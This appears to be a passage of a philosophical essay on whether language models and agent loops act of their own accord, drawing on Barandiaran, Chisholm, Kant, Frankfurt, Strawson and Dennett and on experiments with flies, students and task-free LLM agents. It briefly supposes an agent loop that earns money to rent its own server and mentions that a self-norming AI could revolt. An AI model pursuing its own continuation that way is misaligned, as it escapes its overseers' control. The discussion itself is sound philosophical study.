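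Real bacteria complicate the example. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use and ignores others that it can. Its swimming in those cases depends on what its receptors detect, not on what its metabolism needs. Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose swimming does depend on its metabolism. They leave open whether a mechanism counts as action if it helps an organism but works independently of the rest of it, as a reflex does. If such mechanisms do not count, much of what bacteria do is not action. If they do count, the standard they meet comes largely from past natural selection, which is closer to what training gives a machine.

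### Why a chat model fails

The table applies the conditions to four artefacts, with the bacterium for comparison.

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes: makes its own membrane | Yes: changes how often it tumbles | Yes: needs sugar to go on living |
| Book | No: people decide what counts as one book | No: lies still while a reader turns the pages | No: a misprint is a failure only for people |
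| Thermostat | No: makes and repairs none of its parts | Weakly: switches the heater, always in the same way | No: the owner chooses the temperature |
| Chat model | No: answering neither makes nor sustains it | Barely: a prompt starts each reply, though each word affects the next | No: training and users supply the standards |
| Agent loop | No: people supply and maintain the model and the computer | Partly: its own results and notes shape what it deals with next | No: instructions and training supply the goals |

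The verdicts on the chat model and the agent loop follow Barandiaran and Almendros, who applied the 2009 conditions to ChatGPT. They found it hard even to say which system to assess for individuality. It might be the input as the program transforms it, the fixed set of operations that transforms it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. None of these produces or sustains itself by answering questions.

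Defenders of the view also point out that ChatGPT depends on people to keep it going. This is weaker evidence, because a patient on dialysis depends on other people's machines and can still write a letter. A defender can reply that the patient's body still makes its own cells. That is true, but it means the view requires a thing to make itself, not to manage without help.

On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT's standards came from a training procedure that measured its errors and adjusted it, and that nothing is at stake for it when a reply is wrong. As evidence, they say that language models can find their own mistakes when someone asks, but never notice them otherwise. This is out of date, because models trained to reason at length often go back and correct a step without a new prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss such training, and they could reply that it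 too supplies the standard from outside. Their argument would then rest on where the standard came from, not on a failure to notice mistakes.

They call a model's output "purpose-structured", because people wrote the training texts for purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because later training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. For example, a model's bread recipe puts kneading before baking because the people who wrote the original recipes wanted bread.

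Agent loops do better than bare models on interactional asymmetry. A bare model only responds to its prompt, much as a ball rolls down a slope. In a loop, the model's output changes its later input, so Barandiaran and Almendros describe it as rewriting the landscape it rolls through. They compare a bare language model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs to carry out his plans. The comparison fits how agent software works, but it does not show what a model lacks, since most viewers would say that Leonard acts even in a scene where he has no notes. On Barandiaran and Almendros's own account, he differs from the model because he is a living person with goals of his own.

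### Operations, actions and a library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros use the word "operation" for a sequence of events that somebody can interpret as leading to an end state. Machines carry out operations, and people define the end state. In an action, the agent defines the end. They use "task" for work that can be either. Checking the spelling of a letter, for example, is an operation when a program does it and an action when a secretary does. ChatGPT is therefore automatic but not autonomous, since it does not set its own norms.

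The distinction lets them accept everything a language model visibly does while denying that it acts. It also makes part of their conclusion true by definition. If only agents perform actions, and only systems with norms of their own are agents, then a model without such norms performs only operations, however good its work is.

Barandiaran and Almendros describe ChatGPT as "a *library-that-talks*". They put GPT-3's training text at about 200 billion words, or 2 million books. One person reading 200 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 5,700 years to read it all (they say "more than 500", but their own figures give ten times that). The model has compressed these texts into a form that can reply to a question, which Socrates complained that writing could not do. Floridi described such systems as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros instead call them collective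 intelligence without agency, because the intelligence comes from the many people who wrote the texts.

The description of a language model as a library that talks suits a chat model better than an agent loop, which can cancel a flight rather than only tell someone how to do it. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that a language model can give commands to itself and to other programs as well as take them from people. They also suggest that a language model's lack of its own norms may be a safety feature, because a system that could create its own norms could revolt.

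### Whether the definition only restates life

Barandiaran and colleagues reject the obvious complaint that their definition simply describes living things and so excludes machines for not being alive. They say that being alive is enough to make something an agent but is not necessary, and their definition mentions neither cells nor chemistry. It requires a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help to maintain it.

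Habits could form such a network. A person who walks every morning comes to find it natural and so walks the next day, but the habit fades if they stay in for a few months. Barandiaran and colleagues thought that robots might one day have patterns of behaviour that depend on practice in this way, and that maintaining those patterns could supply norms unrelated to survival. A later paper, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025), traces agency from the self-maintenance of the simplest cells up to human autonomy.

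A better form of the complaint is that Barandiaran and colleagues began with a description almost anyone could accept, that an agent acts according to goals or norms, and then added a requirement that excludes machines. They required the system to generate the norms itself, out of what it needs to keep going. The examples in their table do little to support this requirement. They are a gas in a container, a cell, a person with tremors, a kitten and a bacterium. None is a machine that pursues a goal by changing its methods, so the table gives someone who thinks a chess program has goals no reason to change their mind.

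They defend this step by arguing that a goal which exists only in an observer's description cannot explain what a system does. The same thermostat may be there to keep people comfortable or to protect orchids, and nothing in the device determines which. A bacterium, however, needs sugar no matter how anyone describes it. This is a good reason to think that self-maintenance can be a source of norms, but it does not show that self-maintenance is the only source. Dretske and Butlin locate the source of norms in learning instead, and what a system has learned does not depend on an observer either. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, raises a more general doubt about whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something that people ascribe to them.

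### A machine that has to keep itself running

If needs are what matter, engineers could try to build a machine that has them. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed this in "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (2019). Homeostasis is how a body keeps its temperature, water and other conditions within the limits it can survive. Man and Damasio observed that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but don't ask whose goals they are. They suggested building robots from soft, vulnerable materials full of sensors, so that the robots would detect damage and have to regulate their own condition to keep working. They thought such machines might acquire something equivalent to feelings, and with it a reason to care about what they do.

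Older machines met part of this description. Ashby's homeostat kept its magnets within limits, but nothing happened to the machine if it failed to do so. Walter's tortoises had to recharge, but if one ran flat on the way to its hutch, Walter could charge the battery and it would set off again undamaged, whereas feeding a frog that has starved to death does not revive it.

Whether Man and Damasio's robot would have norms of its own depends on how engineers built it. They could store a number labelled "health" and program the robot to keep it high, but that would be another goal imposed from outside, which Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude. If the engineers instead gave the robot joints that soften and fail when they overheat, overheating would be bad for the robot whatever label anyone gave it. This would be true even though the engineers chose the material, since a frog does not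 choose its skin either.

Individuality is harder for the robot to achieve. It would protect its body without having made it, so it would fail Kant's test. But Barandiaran and Almendros say that an individual must produce itself "or at least" sustain itself, and a robot that repaired its own joints might count as sustaining itself. If so, defenders of the view should accept it as an agent. They would then have to replace the claim that only living things act from themselves with the claim that only self-maintaining things do.

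Software may test this weaker claim sooner than robots. Suppose an agent loop earned money online and used it to rent the server it ran on. Earning the money, renting the server and running the program would each depend on another of the three and stop without it, which looks very much like the network in the 2009 definition. A defender might object that the loop has less to lose than a bacterium. The more convincing reason is that the model itself would survive unchanged on other people's disks, so most of what produces the loop's behaviour would never be at risk. It is less convincing to point out that somebody could keep a copy of all the loop's files and restart it years later, because some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years and then start growing again.

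### Whether a chess move needs a life behind it

This view can seem remote from ordinary actions. When a woman playing chess moves her knight to attack a queen, the move does nothing for her metabolism, and she will be just as healthy if she loses. It is not obvious why having a metabolism should make her move an action when a program's identical move is only an operation.

Barandiaran and Almendros would answer that people maintain an identity as well as a body. The goal of a particular task belongs to a network of interests and plans, which ultimately rests on preserving that identity. They give the example of a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right because doing philosophy well is part of who that philosopher is. The woman may care about her game because she has played since childhood and thinks of herself as a chess player. The program has no such network, and losing a game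 does it no harm.

This answer also helps with people who act against their own survival. A hunger striker damages her body to remain true to a cause, and she is obviously acting. But the answer stretches self-maintenance far beyond what a bacterium does. Homer's gods cannot die, yet they take sides, break promises and hold grudges, and if one of them moved a knight, that would surely be an action. A defender can reply that the gods have their pride to maintain, but then pride, rather than the need to stay alive, explains why the move is an action.

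A chess program might even meet the extended version during training. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that norms can come from outside, as social norms do, provided that the individual adopts them and that success or failure affects it in some way. When a program learns by playing, its losses change the weights that determine its later moves, but after training they no longer do. The same move could therefore be closer to an action in training than in a match. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably reply that the training procedure makes these changes for the engineers' purposes, and that the changes do nothing to keep the program in existence.

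People also make some moves with very little at stake. The woman may be playing a stranger online while she waits for a bus, and forget the game as soon as it ends. Defenders can say that she still acts because she is the kind of being that has concerns, even if this game is not one of them. In Wong's terms, that addresses the problem of agenthood, which is whether she can act at all. It doesn't address the problem of action, which is how her chess moves differ from her hiccups, since both come from the same living body. She chose the moves in order to win, and a need to stay alive does not explain that difference.

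## Human self-determination and the objection that people are prompted too

Most people who say that human beings set themselves going have in mind the kind of choice a chess player makes about her move but not about her hiccups. Philosophers disagree about what this choice consists of. Descartes and Chomsky point to the way people talk, Chisholm to a power to start chains of causes, and Kant to a freedom outside time. Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard look at how people guide and endorse what they do. All these views face the objection that something may prompt people just as surely as a key press prompts a computer.

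### Speech that no stimulus fixes

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes asked how to tell a human being from a machine built to look like one. He could easily imagine a machine that uttered words in response to what someone did to it, such as a cry of pain when someone touched it in a certain place. But he thought no machine could arrange words in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said in its presence, as even the least intelligent people can. His follower Géraud de Cordemoy added in 1668 that people's words need not reflect the state they are in. Someone with a toothache can talk about the price of candles, and the remark may give a listener a new idea related to what they were already thinking about.

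The linguist Noam Chomsky revived this line of thought in the twentieth century. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* (2026) describes ordinary speech as combining three features: it is unlimited in variety, it is stimulus-free, meaning that no identifiable stimulus in the surroundings determines it, and it still suits the situation. Words drawn from a hat are varied but don't make sense together, while a smoke alarm suits the situation only because smoke sets it off.

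In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) attacked Skinner's attempt to explain speech by its stimuli. Skinner, a psychologist known for his experiments on animals, wanted to identify the variables that control what people say. He described them in terms such as "stimulus" and "reinforcement", which had reasonably clear meanings in the laboratory, where an experimenter can say in advance that a light is the stimulus for a rat's lever-pressing. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would say that some subtle property of the painting controlled the response. Chomsky pointed out that the same person might have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, or might have mentioned last summer's camping trip. Skinner could find a stimulus to match any of these remarks, but only after hearing it.

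Chomsky later said that circumstances incite and incline people to act but do not compel them. A dinner guest who finds the soup too salty has a reason to mention it, but may instead praise the bread or keep quiet.

But a remark may have a cause even if nobody can identify a stimulus for it, just as a leaf doesn't move itself merely because nobody can predict where it will blow. The philosopher Georges Rey holds that human speech is just as "compelled" as the motions of any machine. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* replies that this assumes what is in dispute. It adds that even a complete map of the physiology of speaking would show only what makes speech possible, not why people find the right words for the occasion. It accepts, however, that science may one day explain ordinary speech.

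This is a good reply to Skinner, who promised to name the stimuli and could not. It is weaker against someone who looks for causes inside the speaker, where Chomsky thought psychologists should look. In Dretske's terms, the painting is a triggering cause, and a lifetime of learning is the structuring cause that makes one viewer think of Holland and another of camping. Stimulus-free speech therefore shows that people's surroundings determine very little of what they say, but something else may still determine it.

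Descartes's own test no longer separates people from machines very well, since language models reply sensibly to most of what people type. Defenders of the test now rely on stimulus-freedom, arguing that a model's output is always tied to an input. Experiments with idle models can help to check this claim.

### Starting a chain of causes

In Book VIII of the *Physics*, Aristotle gives the example of a man who moves his hand, which moves a staff, which moves a stone. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm used this example in *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964) to argue that people can begin a series of events without anything causing them to do so.

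Chisholm considers a man who shoots someone. If the man is responsible, there was a moment when he could have either fired or refrained. He could not have refrained if somebody forced his finger on to the trigger or hypnotised him into firing. Chisholm sees no difference in principle if the man's own desires and beliefs caused him to fire, unless those had been in his power too. A weak-willed man overcome by a flood of desire has no more alternative than a weak dam has in a flood. But if nothing caused the shot, nobody was responsible for it. Chisholm concludes that at least one event in a responsible act is caused by the man himself and not by another event.

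Jonathan Edwards, G. E. Moore and others had tried to avoid any such conclusion. They said that "he could have done otherwise" means only that he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to, which can be true even if earlier events caused everything he did. Chisholm answered that even if the man would have held his fire had he chosen to, he might have been unable to make that choice.

Chisholm distinguished "transeunt" causation, in which one event causes another, from "immanent" causation, in which an agent causes an event. When a man moves a stone with a staff, events in his brain make his muscles contract, which moves his hand, then the staff, then the stone. Each of these steps is transeunt causation, but the man also causes some event immanently, presumably in his brain. He does not have to know about it. Someone who picks up a staff also stirs the air and moves a shadow without noticing,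 and Chisholm thought that people cause events in their brains just as unwittingly.

It is hard to say how the man causing the brain event differs from the event just happening. He cannot have done something else to bring it about, because that would be a further event. Chisholm answered that the man caused the event in one case and not in the other, and that nothing more informative can be said. He thought causation between events was no clearer, since it is equally hard to say what "the staff's movement caused the stone's" adds to "the staff moved and then the stone moved". Following Thomas Reid, he suggested that people get the idea of a cause from their own power to produce effects.

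But causation by a person is more obscure than causation by an event. People can check whether the staff moves the stone by holding the staff still. No comparable experiment would show whether the man caused a brain event or nothing did. C. D. Broad had already raised another problem about timing. The man exists all day, so his existence cannot explain why the event happens at two minutes past three. If something in him changed at that moment, that change is an event and seems to be the cause.

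Chisholm's theory also gives less support than it seems to for the everyday contrast between people and books or computers. He wrote that when people act responsibly, each of them is "a prime mover unmoved". But he granted that, perhaps more often than not, people's desires arise in conditions that leave them no alternative. On his view, then, a hungry man who eats his lunch may not be the prime mover of that action.

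At other times, Chisholm says that desires "incline without necessitating", a phrase he took from Leibniz. His example is an official who would never ask for a bribe but who, on learning that someone is about to leave $10,000 behind the garage, cannot bring himself to prevent it. The motive inclines him because he cannot resist letting the bribe happen, but it does not necessitate because he can resist arranging it. This account fits the official well, but it explains inclination by something he is unable to do, so it does not fit the dinner guest, who can mention the soup or not.

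### The freedom of a turnspit

Chisholm's critics might say that people are free as long as the causes of their actions lie inside them. Kant called that idea a "wretched subterfuge" in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). In that sense, he said, a projectile in flight moves freely because nothing is pushing it any longer, and a clock moves freely because it turns its own hands. People would be free because their own ideas and desires produce their actions, but those ideas and desires have causes in the past, which nobody has power over. Freedom of this kind would be no better than "the freedom of a turnspit", a device that keeps turning meat over a fire by itself once someone has wound it.

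A mechanism that needed no one to wind it would still not be free. Kant argued that even a person whose existence depended on nothing outside them would not be free if each of their states followed necessarily from the one before, because they could continue the series but not begin it. This argument counts against both sides of the dispute about machines. An internal cause, such as the timer in a computer or the hunger in a frog's stomach, is not enough for self-determination.

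Kant also thought that awareness was not enough for freedom. He wrote that if his own theory were false, human beings would be like the automata of Jacques de Vaucanson, who built a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck. Self-consciousness would make such an automaton a thinking one, but it would be deluded if it took its feeling of spontaneity for freedom.

Kant's solution relies on his theory that time belongs only to the way things appear to people. A thief as he appears is part of nature, and past events made his theft inevitable. But the thief as he is in himself is outside time, so nothing precedes his choice and he could have left the theft undone. Kant accepted that someone who knew all of a man's motives and circumstances could predict his conduct as reliably as an eclipse, yet held that the man would still be free. Kant's evidence is that a thief who blames bad habits still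 reproaches himself, because he recognises that he ought to have acted differently.

It is hard to see what choosing outside time could be, since choosing ordinarily means being undecided and then deciding, which takes time. Kant admitted that his solution was hard to explain clearly, and asked whether any other was easier. His solution is also hard to use against machines. On his theory, a computer too is an appearance of something, and its predictability does not show what that something is like, since people may be equally predictable. He would have to say that people recognise obligations and computers do not. This difference is plausible, but it concerns what people can understand, and a person could have that understanding whether or not something outside had set them thinking.

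### Guiding and endorsing an action

Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action because of what the agent is doing while it happens, not because of what came before it. "The Problem of Action" (1978) describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver may be content with its speed and direction and never intervene, but he still guides it because he is ready to steer or brake if he needs to. Frankfurt thought that agents guide their own bodies in a similar way when they act. A spider walking along the ground guides its legs, but not if a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. It is useful that a person's pupils widen in dim light, but a mechanism in the body adjusts them, not the person.

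Since spiders can guide their movements, guidance does not set people apart. One possible difference, which Frankfurt proposed in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), is that people have desires about which of their desires should move them. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. When he takes the drug, he feels that a force other than himself has made him do it. A willing addict is just as dependent but is glad of the craving. Frankfurt called a creature without any such higher-order desire a "wanton", and thought that animals and very young children were wantons.

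Gary Watson's "Free Agency" (1975) objects that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, with no clear reason to represent the person any more than the craving does. If the second desire needs the support of a third, the third will need a fourth. Frankfurt thought that a person could end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. People do stop somewhere, but the same doubt applies to their decision to stop, which might come from exhaustion or a persuasive advertisement.

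In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that a movement is someone's action only if it comes from the person as a unified whole and not from some force at work in the person. People achieve this unity by acting on principles they can endorse as giving them reasons. In one of her examples, a student named Jeremy sits down to study for an exam, but feels restless and goes for a walk. He goes into a bookshop when a title catches his eye, and before he finds the book he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer and is in too much pain to study. Jeremy has a reason for each step, yet he does almost nothing he set out to do. His surroundings or his body prompt him each time, as happens to everyone, but he lacks a commitment that would hold through the next prompt.

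Korsgaard's view may seem paradoxical, because people would have to exist already in order to constitute themselves. She compares the process with life. A giraffe constantly makes itself into a giraffe by eating leaves and turning them into its own body, and no earlier self has to start the process, so the paradox is only apparent. This resembles Barandiaran and colleagues' idea of an organism that maintains itself, with reasons taking the place of sugar. But a giraffe inherits its way of making itself from its parents, and people presumably get their first principles from somewhere too.

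### Aristotle's doubt about animals

In *Physics* VIII.2, Aristotle considers an objection to his argument that there has always been motion. The objection is that an animal can be completely still and then walk, although nothing outside has moved it, and that if this can happen in an animal, it could have happened in the universe as a whole.

Aristotle replies that the animal only seems to start from rest. Some part of it is always moving, and its surroundings may be the cause. Motions that the surroundings produce in the body can stir thought or desire, which then moves the whole animal. He gives the example of sleepers, who perceive nothing and yet are woken by some motion within them. In the sixth chapter he adds that animals sleep while they digest food, then wake and move once it has spread through the body, so their movement originally comes from outside.

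The man who moves the hand is therefore not the uncaused cause that Chisholm took him to be. People's actions can still be voluntary by Aristotle's account in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which requires that the action originate in the agent and that the agent know the circumstances. That origin can itself have causes.

Aristotle's account of sleep is out of date, but the general point is hard to deny, since people need food and air and often wake because of light or noise. These examples mostly concern triggers, though. Breakfast may explain why a woman has the energy to act this morning, but not why she writes to her sister instead of cleaning the kitchen. Someone who believes in self-determination can say that the thinking between the trigger and the action is her own contribution.

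### Strawson's regress

The philosopher Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, aims his argument at exactly that contribution. He argues that people cannot be truly responsible for what they do, whether or not past events determine everything. In slightly condensed form, the steps are:

1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are mentally, including what they want and value.
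2. To be truly responsible for what they do, they must therefore be truly responsible for how they are mentally, at least in some respects.
3. For that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and have succeeded in bringing it about.
4. Nobody can make such a choice without already having some principles of choice, P1, such as preferences or ideals.
5. To be truly responsible for the result, they must be truly responsible for having P1, so they must have chosen P1 as well.
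6. They could choose P1 only in the light of earlier principles, P2, and so on.
7. True self-determination would require someone to complete an infinite series of such choices, which is impossible.

Suppose a timid student joins a debating club to become braver, because she admires courage. If she once chose to admire it, she must have had some earlier reason, perhaps that she wanted to be like her aunt. Sooner or later the explanation reaches something she did not choose, such as her temperament or the family she was born into. Strawson allows that people can change themselves, and the student may well become braver, but he denies that such changes can make anyone ultimately responsible for how they are.

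Chance does not help explain how people could determine themselves. The philosopher Robert Kane suggested that people shape themselves when they make difficult choices, through efforts of will whose outcome is not determined in advance. Strawson asks why a person whose effort happens to turn out well is not merely lucky. He also considers a self that is separate from a person's character and decides between the person's competing desires. That self would also decide as it does because of the way it is, so the regress would start again.

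Chisholm would reject the first step, because he held that no list of someone's beliefs and desires implies what that person will try to do. Strawson would say that anything a person does happens by chance if it doesn't result from how that person is. They disagree about whether "the person did it" describes a third possibility, and neither has an argument that the other would have to accept.

Strawson uses "truly responsible" to mean responsible in a way that would make sense of the idea that punishing someone in hell forever could be just. He thinks people who aren't religious believe in this kind of responsibility too. He imagines someone going to buy a cake with their last ten pounds and seeing a person collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. At that moment, whether to give the money or buy the cake seems entirely up to the shopper. Strawson thinks this feeling would persist even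 in someone who accepted his argument.

Strawson's regress argument shows that, unless Chisholm or Kant is right, people are not the first source of what they do. This conclusion is often mistaken for the claim that people do not act. But the argument begins with people who act for reasons, so it cannot show that there are none. The person outside the shop either gives the money or buys the cake, and nobody else does it for them. Anyone who combines Strawson's conclusion with the relay premise, that a thing which something outside sets going does not itself act, must conclude that people never act, and it is much easier to give up the relay premise than to accept that.

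Explaining a decision is also different from making one. Hampshire (1967) maintains in *Freedom of Mind* that whatever causes of belief people discover, it will still be up to each person to decide, in the light of argument, what to believe and aim at. Suppose a psychologist tells a juror that her upbringing inclines her to trust police officers. She cannot find out whether an officer is lying by waiting to see what her upbringing makes her think. She has to weigh the evidence, and she may now weigh it more carefully. Strawson can accept this and add that her upbringing also affects how carefully she weighs it. It probably does, but she still reaches the verdict herself.

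### Self-control without a first cause

Daniel Dennett thought that arguments like Strawson's rest on the mistaken assumption that responsibility must begin with a first act of self-creation. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), he compared them with an argument that mammals do not exist. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there have been only a finite number of mammals. The first mammal would therefore have needed a mammal for a mother, which is impossible, so there are no mammals. In fact, mammals developed over many generations from animals that were not mammals, and no single birth marked the change. Dennett thought that a responsible adult could develop from an irresponsible baby in the same gradual way.

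Strawson replies that philosophers who make responsibility compatible with determinism are describing something weaker than what he means by true responsibility, and that many of them happily admit it. Gradual growth would not make the student responsible for the temperament she started with. Strawson therefore seems right that eternal punishment could never be fair. But a person can write a letter without being responsible in his sense, so Dennett's weaker standard is more useful for deciding who acts.

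In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett explained that standard in terms of control. A controls B if A can put B into whichever of B's normal states A wants, as someone with a radio transmitter can do with a model aeroplane. A distant spacecraft is harder to control, because a radio signal takes several minutes to reach even Mars and the spacecraft may need to correct its course before a reply arrives. Engineers therefore build it to detect and correct its own errors. They give up some control to the spacecraft, although they designed all of it.

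This definition also exposes a weakness in Chisholm's argument. He treated a man's desires as equivalent to a hypnotist because either would cause the shot. But a hypnotist can watch the man and try again if the first instruction fails. Past events cannot adjust anything, so they cause what people do without controlling them. Cases in which one person arranges another's choices are harder, and they bear on whether the person who starts a process is the one who acts.

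Self-control of this kind comes in degrees. A small child who wants to save a sweet for later may eat it at once, an older one may put it in a drawer, and an adult may avoid buying sweets. All three have the desire, but the older ones are better at foreseeing and managing it. Dennett's view implies that a thermostat has a tiny amount of control too. Critics may find this absurd, but it is no stranger than saying that a puddle and an ocean both contain water, as long as nobody concludes that a thermostat can do what a person can.

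### What being prompted rules out

If only an uncaused start counts as acting from oneself, books and computers do not act from themselves, but people may not either. Watching people will not settle the matter, because an action caused by an agent, in Chisholm's sense, looks just like one caused by a desire. An uncaused start is also not enough. Some computers generate random numbers from electrical noise, and many physicists think that nothing earlier fixes every detail of such noise. Using the noise to time a backup would not make a computer an agent. Chisholm would agree, since he held that an event that merely happens is nobody's doing.

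The result is different if guidance is what counts. When a telephone rings and a woman gets up to answer it, the ringing prompts her, but she steers round the chair and turns back if she smells something burning. Answering the telephone is still something she does. Likewise, what follows when a timer wakes an agent loop could still be an action. The loop may check whether a command worked and try another if it did not, which looks like guidance. But this might instead be like the widening of a pupil, a useful adjustment that a mechanism makes without anyone acting. Frankfurt's distinction cannot decide between these descriptions, because applying it requires knowing whether there is an agent to do the guiding, which is Wong's problem of agenthood.

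Endorsement is a harder standard for machines to meet. A language model can easily write that it disapproves of one of its own aims, since people often write such things. Better evidence would be a stable preference among its aims that changed what it did when nobody had asked about it. An owner's standing instruction never to send an email without permission may look similar, because it overrides other goals, but the owner supplied it. Parents supply rules too, but a daughter taught never to lie may later decide that some lies are kind and change the rule for that reason. The comparison with people therefore depends on whether a machine can reject or revise a rule for a reason of its own. A machine might have or lack that ability whether a person, a timer or nothing started it.

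## What animals, people and language models do when given no task

Researchers have left fruit flies, students and language models without a task to see what they do of their own accord. A parent can learn about a child in the same way, by leaving her alone in a room full of toys. The results are easy to misread, because an experimenter who sets no task may still supply much else that influences behavior.

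An experimenter can withhold any of four things, and each goes further than the one before it:

- a task, such as building a tower
- a suggestion of what to be like or how to pass the time, such as "you are curious"
- a bare signal to continue
- any signal at all, including a change in the surroundings that nobody meant as a signal

An agent told "You are free, and you love exploring" has no task, but it has a fairly clear hint about how to behave. The table shows what was still present in seven experiments without a task.

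| Experiment | Task | Suggestion | Signal during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in simulated rooms | Explore and gather information | Yes | After every step |
| Students with a shock button | Entertain yourself with your thoughts | Yes: the button | None for 15 minutes |
| Agents with a notebook and an operator | None | Yes: explore | Every cycle |
| Agents on an island | None | Yes: curious, easily bored | Whenever they stopped |
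| Agents on the same island with a shorter prompt | None | Mostly removed | Whenever they stopped |
| Chat model that received only an opening marker | None | None in words | The marker |
| Tethered fruit flies | None | None | None that changed |

The students had more instruction than most of the agents, but nobody prompted them after the experimenter left the room. No row shows a language model without any signal, because a model computes nothing between calls. Experiments on language models can therefore show something about what an agent chooses to do, but in all of them something else starts the model.

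### Fruit flies with nothing to look at

In 2007 Alexander Maye, Björn Brembs and colleagues published *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, a study of fruit flies in flight. They attached each fly to a meter that measured how hard it was trying to turn. Some flies were surrounded only by a plain white screen, which stayed the same for half an hour whatever they did. These flies still kept trying to turn left and right in sudden bursts.

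A fly that only responded to its surroundings should behave steadily when they never change, unless noise in its nerves occasionally sets off a turn. Maye and colleagues tested whether such noise could explain flies' turns in constant surroundings by measuring the time between them. If turns happen at random at a constant average rate, the probability of waiting longer than a time *t* for the next one is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average wait. With an average wait of one second, only about one turn in 22,000 would follow a wait of more than ten seconds. The flies' turns did not fit this formula. They came in clusters separated by long pauses, which was closer to a power law, where each doubling of the wait divides its probability by the same factor and long waits are much more likely.

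Maye and colleagues concluded that the fly's brain contains circuits that start turns without any outside cue, and that small differences can grow in these circuits. Brembs developed the idea in a 2011 paper, *Towards a Scientific Concept of Free Will as a Biological Trait*. He argued that brains mainly produce activity and check what it leads to, rather than wait for input and respond to it. He also argued that being unpredictable is useful. Many fish flee from a disturbance in the water with the same fast turn every time, and the tentacled snake exploits this by moving its body on one side of a fish so that the fish turns towards its mouth. Brembs used "free will" to mean an ability, which animals have to different degrees, to behave differently in the same circumstances, not a soul or an uncaused cause.

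The study is good evidence that nothing outside the flies determined when they turned, but the experimenters did prompt the flying itself. A fly begins to beat its wings when its feet lose contact with the ground, and these flies were hanging from a meter. Similarly, somebody had to switch on Grey Walter's robot tortoises, but they then roamed in the dark without further signals.

The evidence that the flies chose anything is much weaker, because a short program that drew its waiting times from a power law could produce turns with the same statistics. Brembs can answer that variability helps the fly to survive but does nothing for the program. That may be true, but it is the argument from life again, and the intervals between turns are not evidence for it.

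### People left alone with their thoughts

The psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues described eleven studies in *Just Think*, a 2014 paper in *Science*. In most of them, people sat alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, without a phone, a book or a pen. In the first six studies, about half rated their enjoyment at or below the middle of the scale, and nearly nine in ten said their minds had wandered at least somewhat. When others did the same at home, about a third admitted to cheating, for example by listening to music.

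In the best-known study, participants first felt a mild electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. The experimenters then asked them to entertain themselves with their thoughts for 15 minutes, and told them they could press a button to get the shock again. Of the 42 people who had said they would pay to avoid it, 18 gave themselves at least one shock (12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women). Most of them pressed the button only a few times, but one man pressed it 190 times.

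In a commentary, *Is Thinking Really Aversive?*, Kieran Fox and colleagues disputed newspaper reports that people would rather have electric shocks than think. They wrote that the average ratings were close to the middle of the scale, so most people had found thinking neither very pleasant nor very unpleasant. The shock button was also the only thing in the room to try, and the experimenters had drawn attention to it. Someone who presses it once may be curious whether the shock feels the same the second time.

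The students' mind-wandering tells us more about what people do unprompted than the shocks do, because they kept thinking without anyone sending them a message every few minutes. But the shocks show that a person can need stimulation and still act of their own accord, since some people who had none from outside provided their own.

People with the same button and the same instructions behaved differently, so the button did not determine what each person did, but something else may have. The difference between the men and the women suggests that something about the participants, whether temperament or upbringing, affected how they responded. Similarly, when several language models respond differently to the same invitation, something other than the invitation may still have determined their responses.

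### Language models told to do what they want

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six language models from four companies three times each, for a total of 18 runs of ten cycles. In each cycle the agent could save notes, search them, and send messages to a human operator. It ended the cycle with a note to itself, and the software immediately started the next cycle with that note and the history so far.

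Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project. One agent, which ran OpenAI's o3, became interested in a route-finding method based on how ants follow scent trails. It added a "negative" scent to mark bad routes, worked out the mathematics for a small case and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it went through the code step by step and found four bugs. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One that ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin the next cycle with a message to the operator, but it began by reading its own notes, and then revised the experiment. In the other seven runs, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

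These agents had no task, but their system prompt, the text a model receives before anything else, contained plenty of suggestions. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose for itself what to explore, so an agent that explored anything was following instructions. The prompt also described the agent as existing in cycles, with a memory that lasted between them. The agents had almost no other information and nothing to do except write, so it is not surprising that so many of them wrote about themselves.

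The operator's replies also changed what some agents did, though he wrote only when an agent had written to him. He told the Gemini agent that the purpose was to see what would emerge if an agent could investigate whatever interested it. When an Opus agent tried to connect its own existence with Gödel's theorems, he questioned the connection, and the agent turned to scientific theories of consciousness instead. On average, agents running o3 sent him fewer than one message per run, while those running Claude Sonnet 4 sent more than eight.

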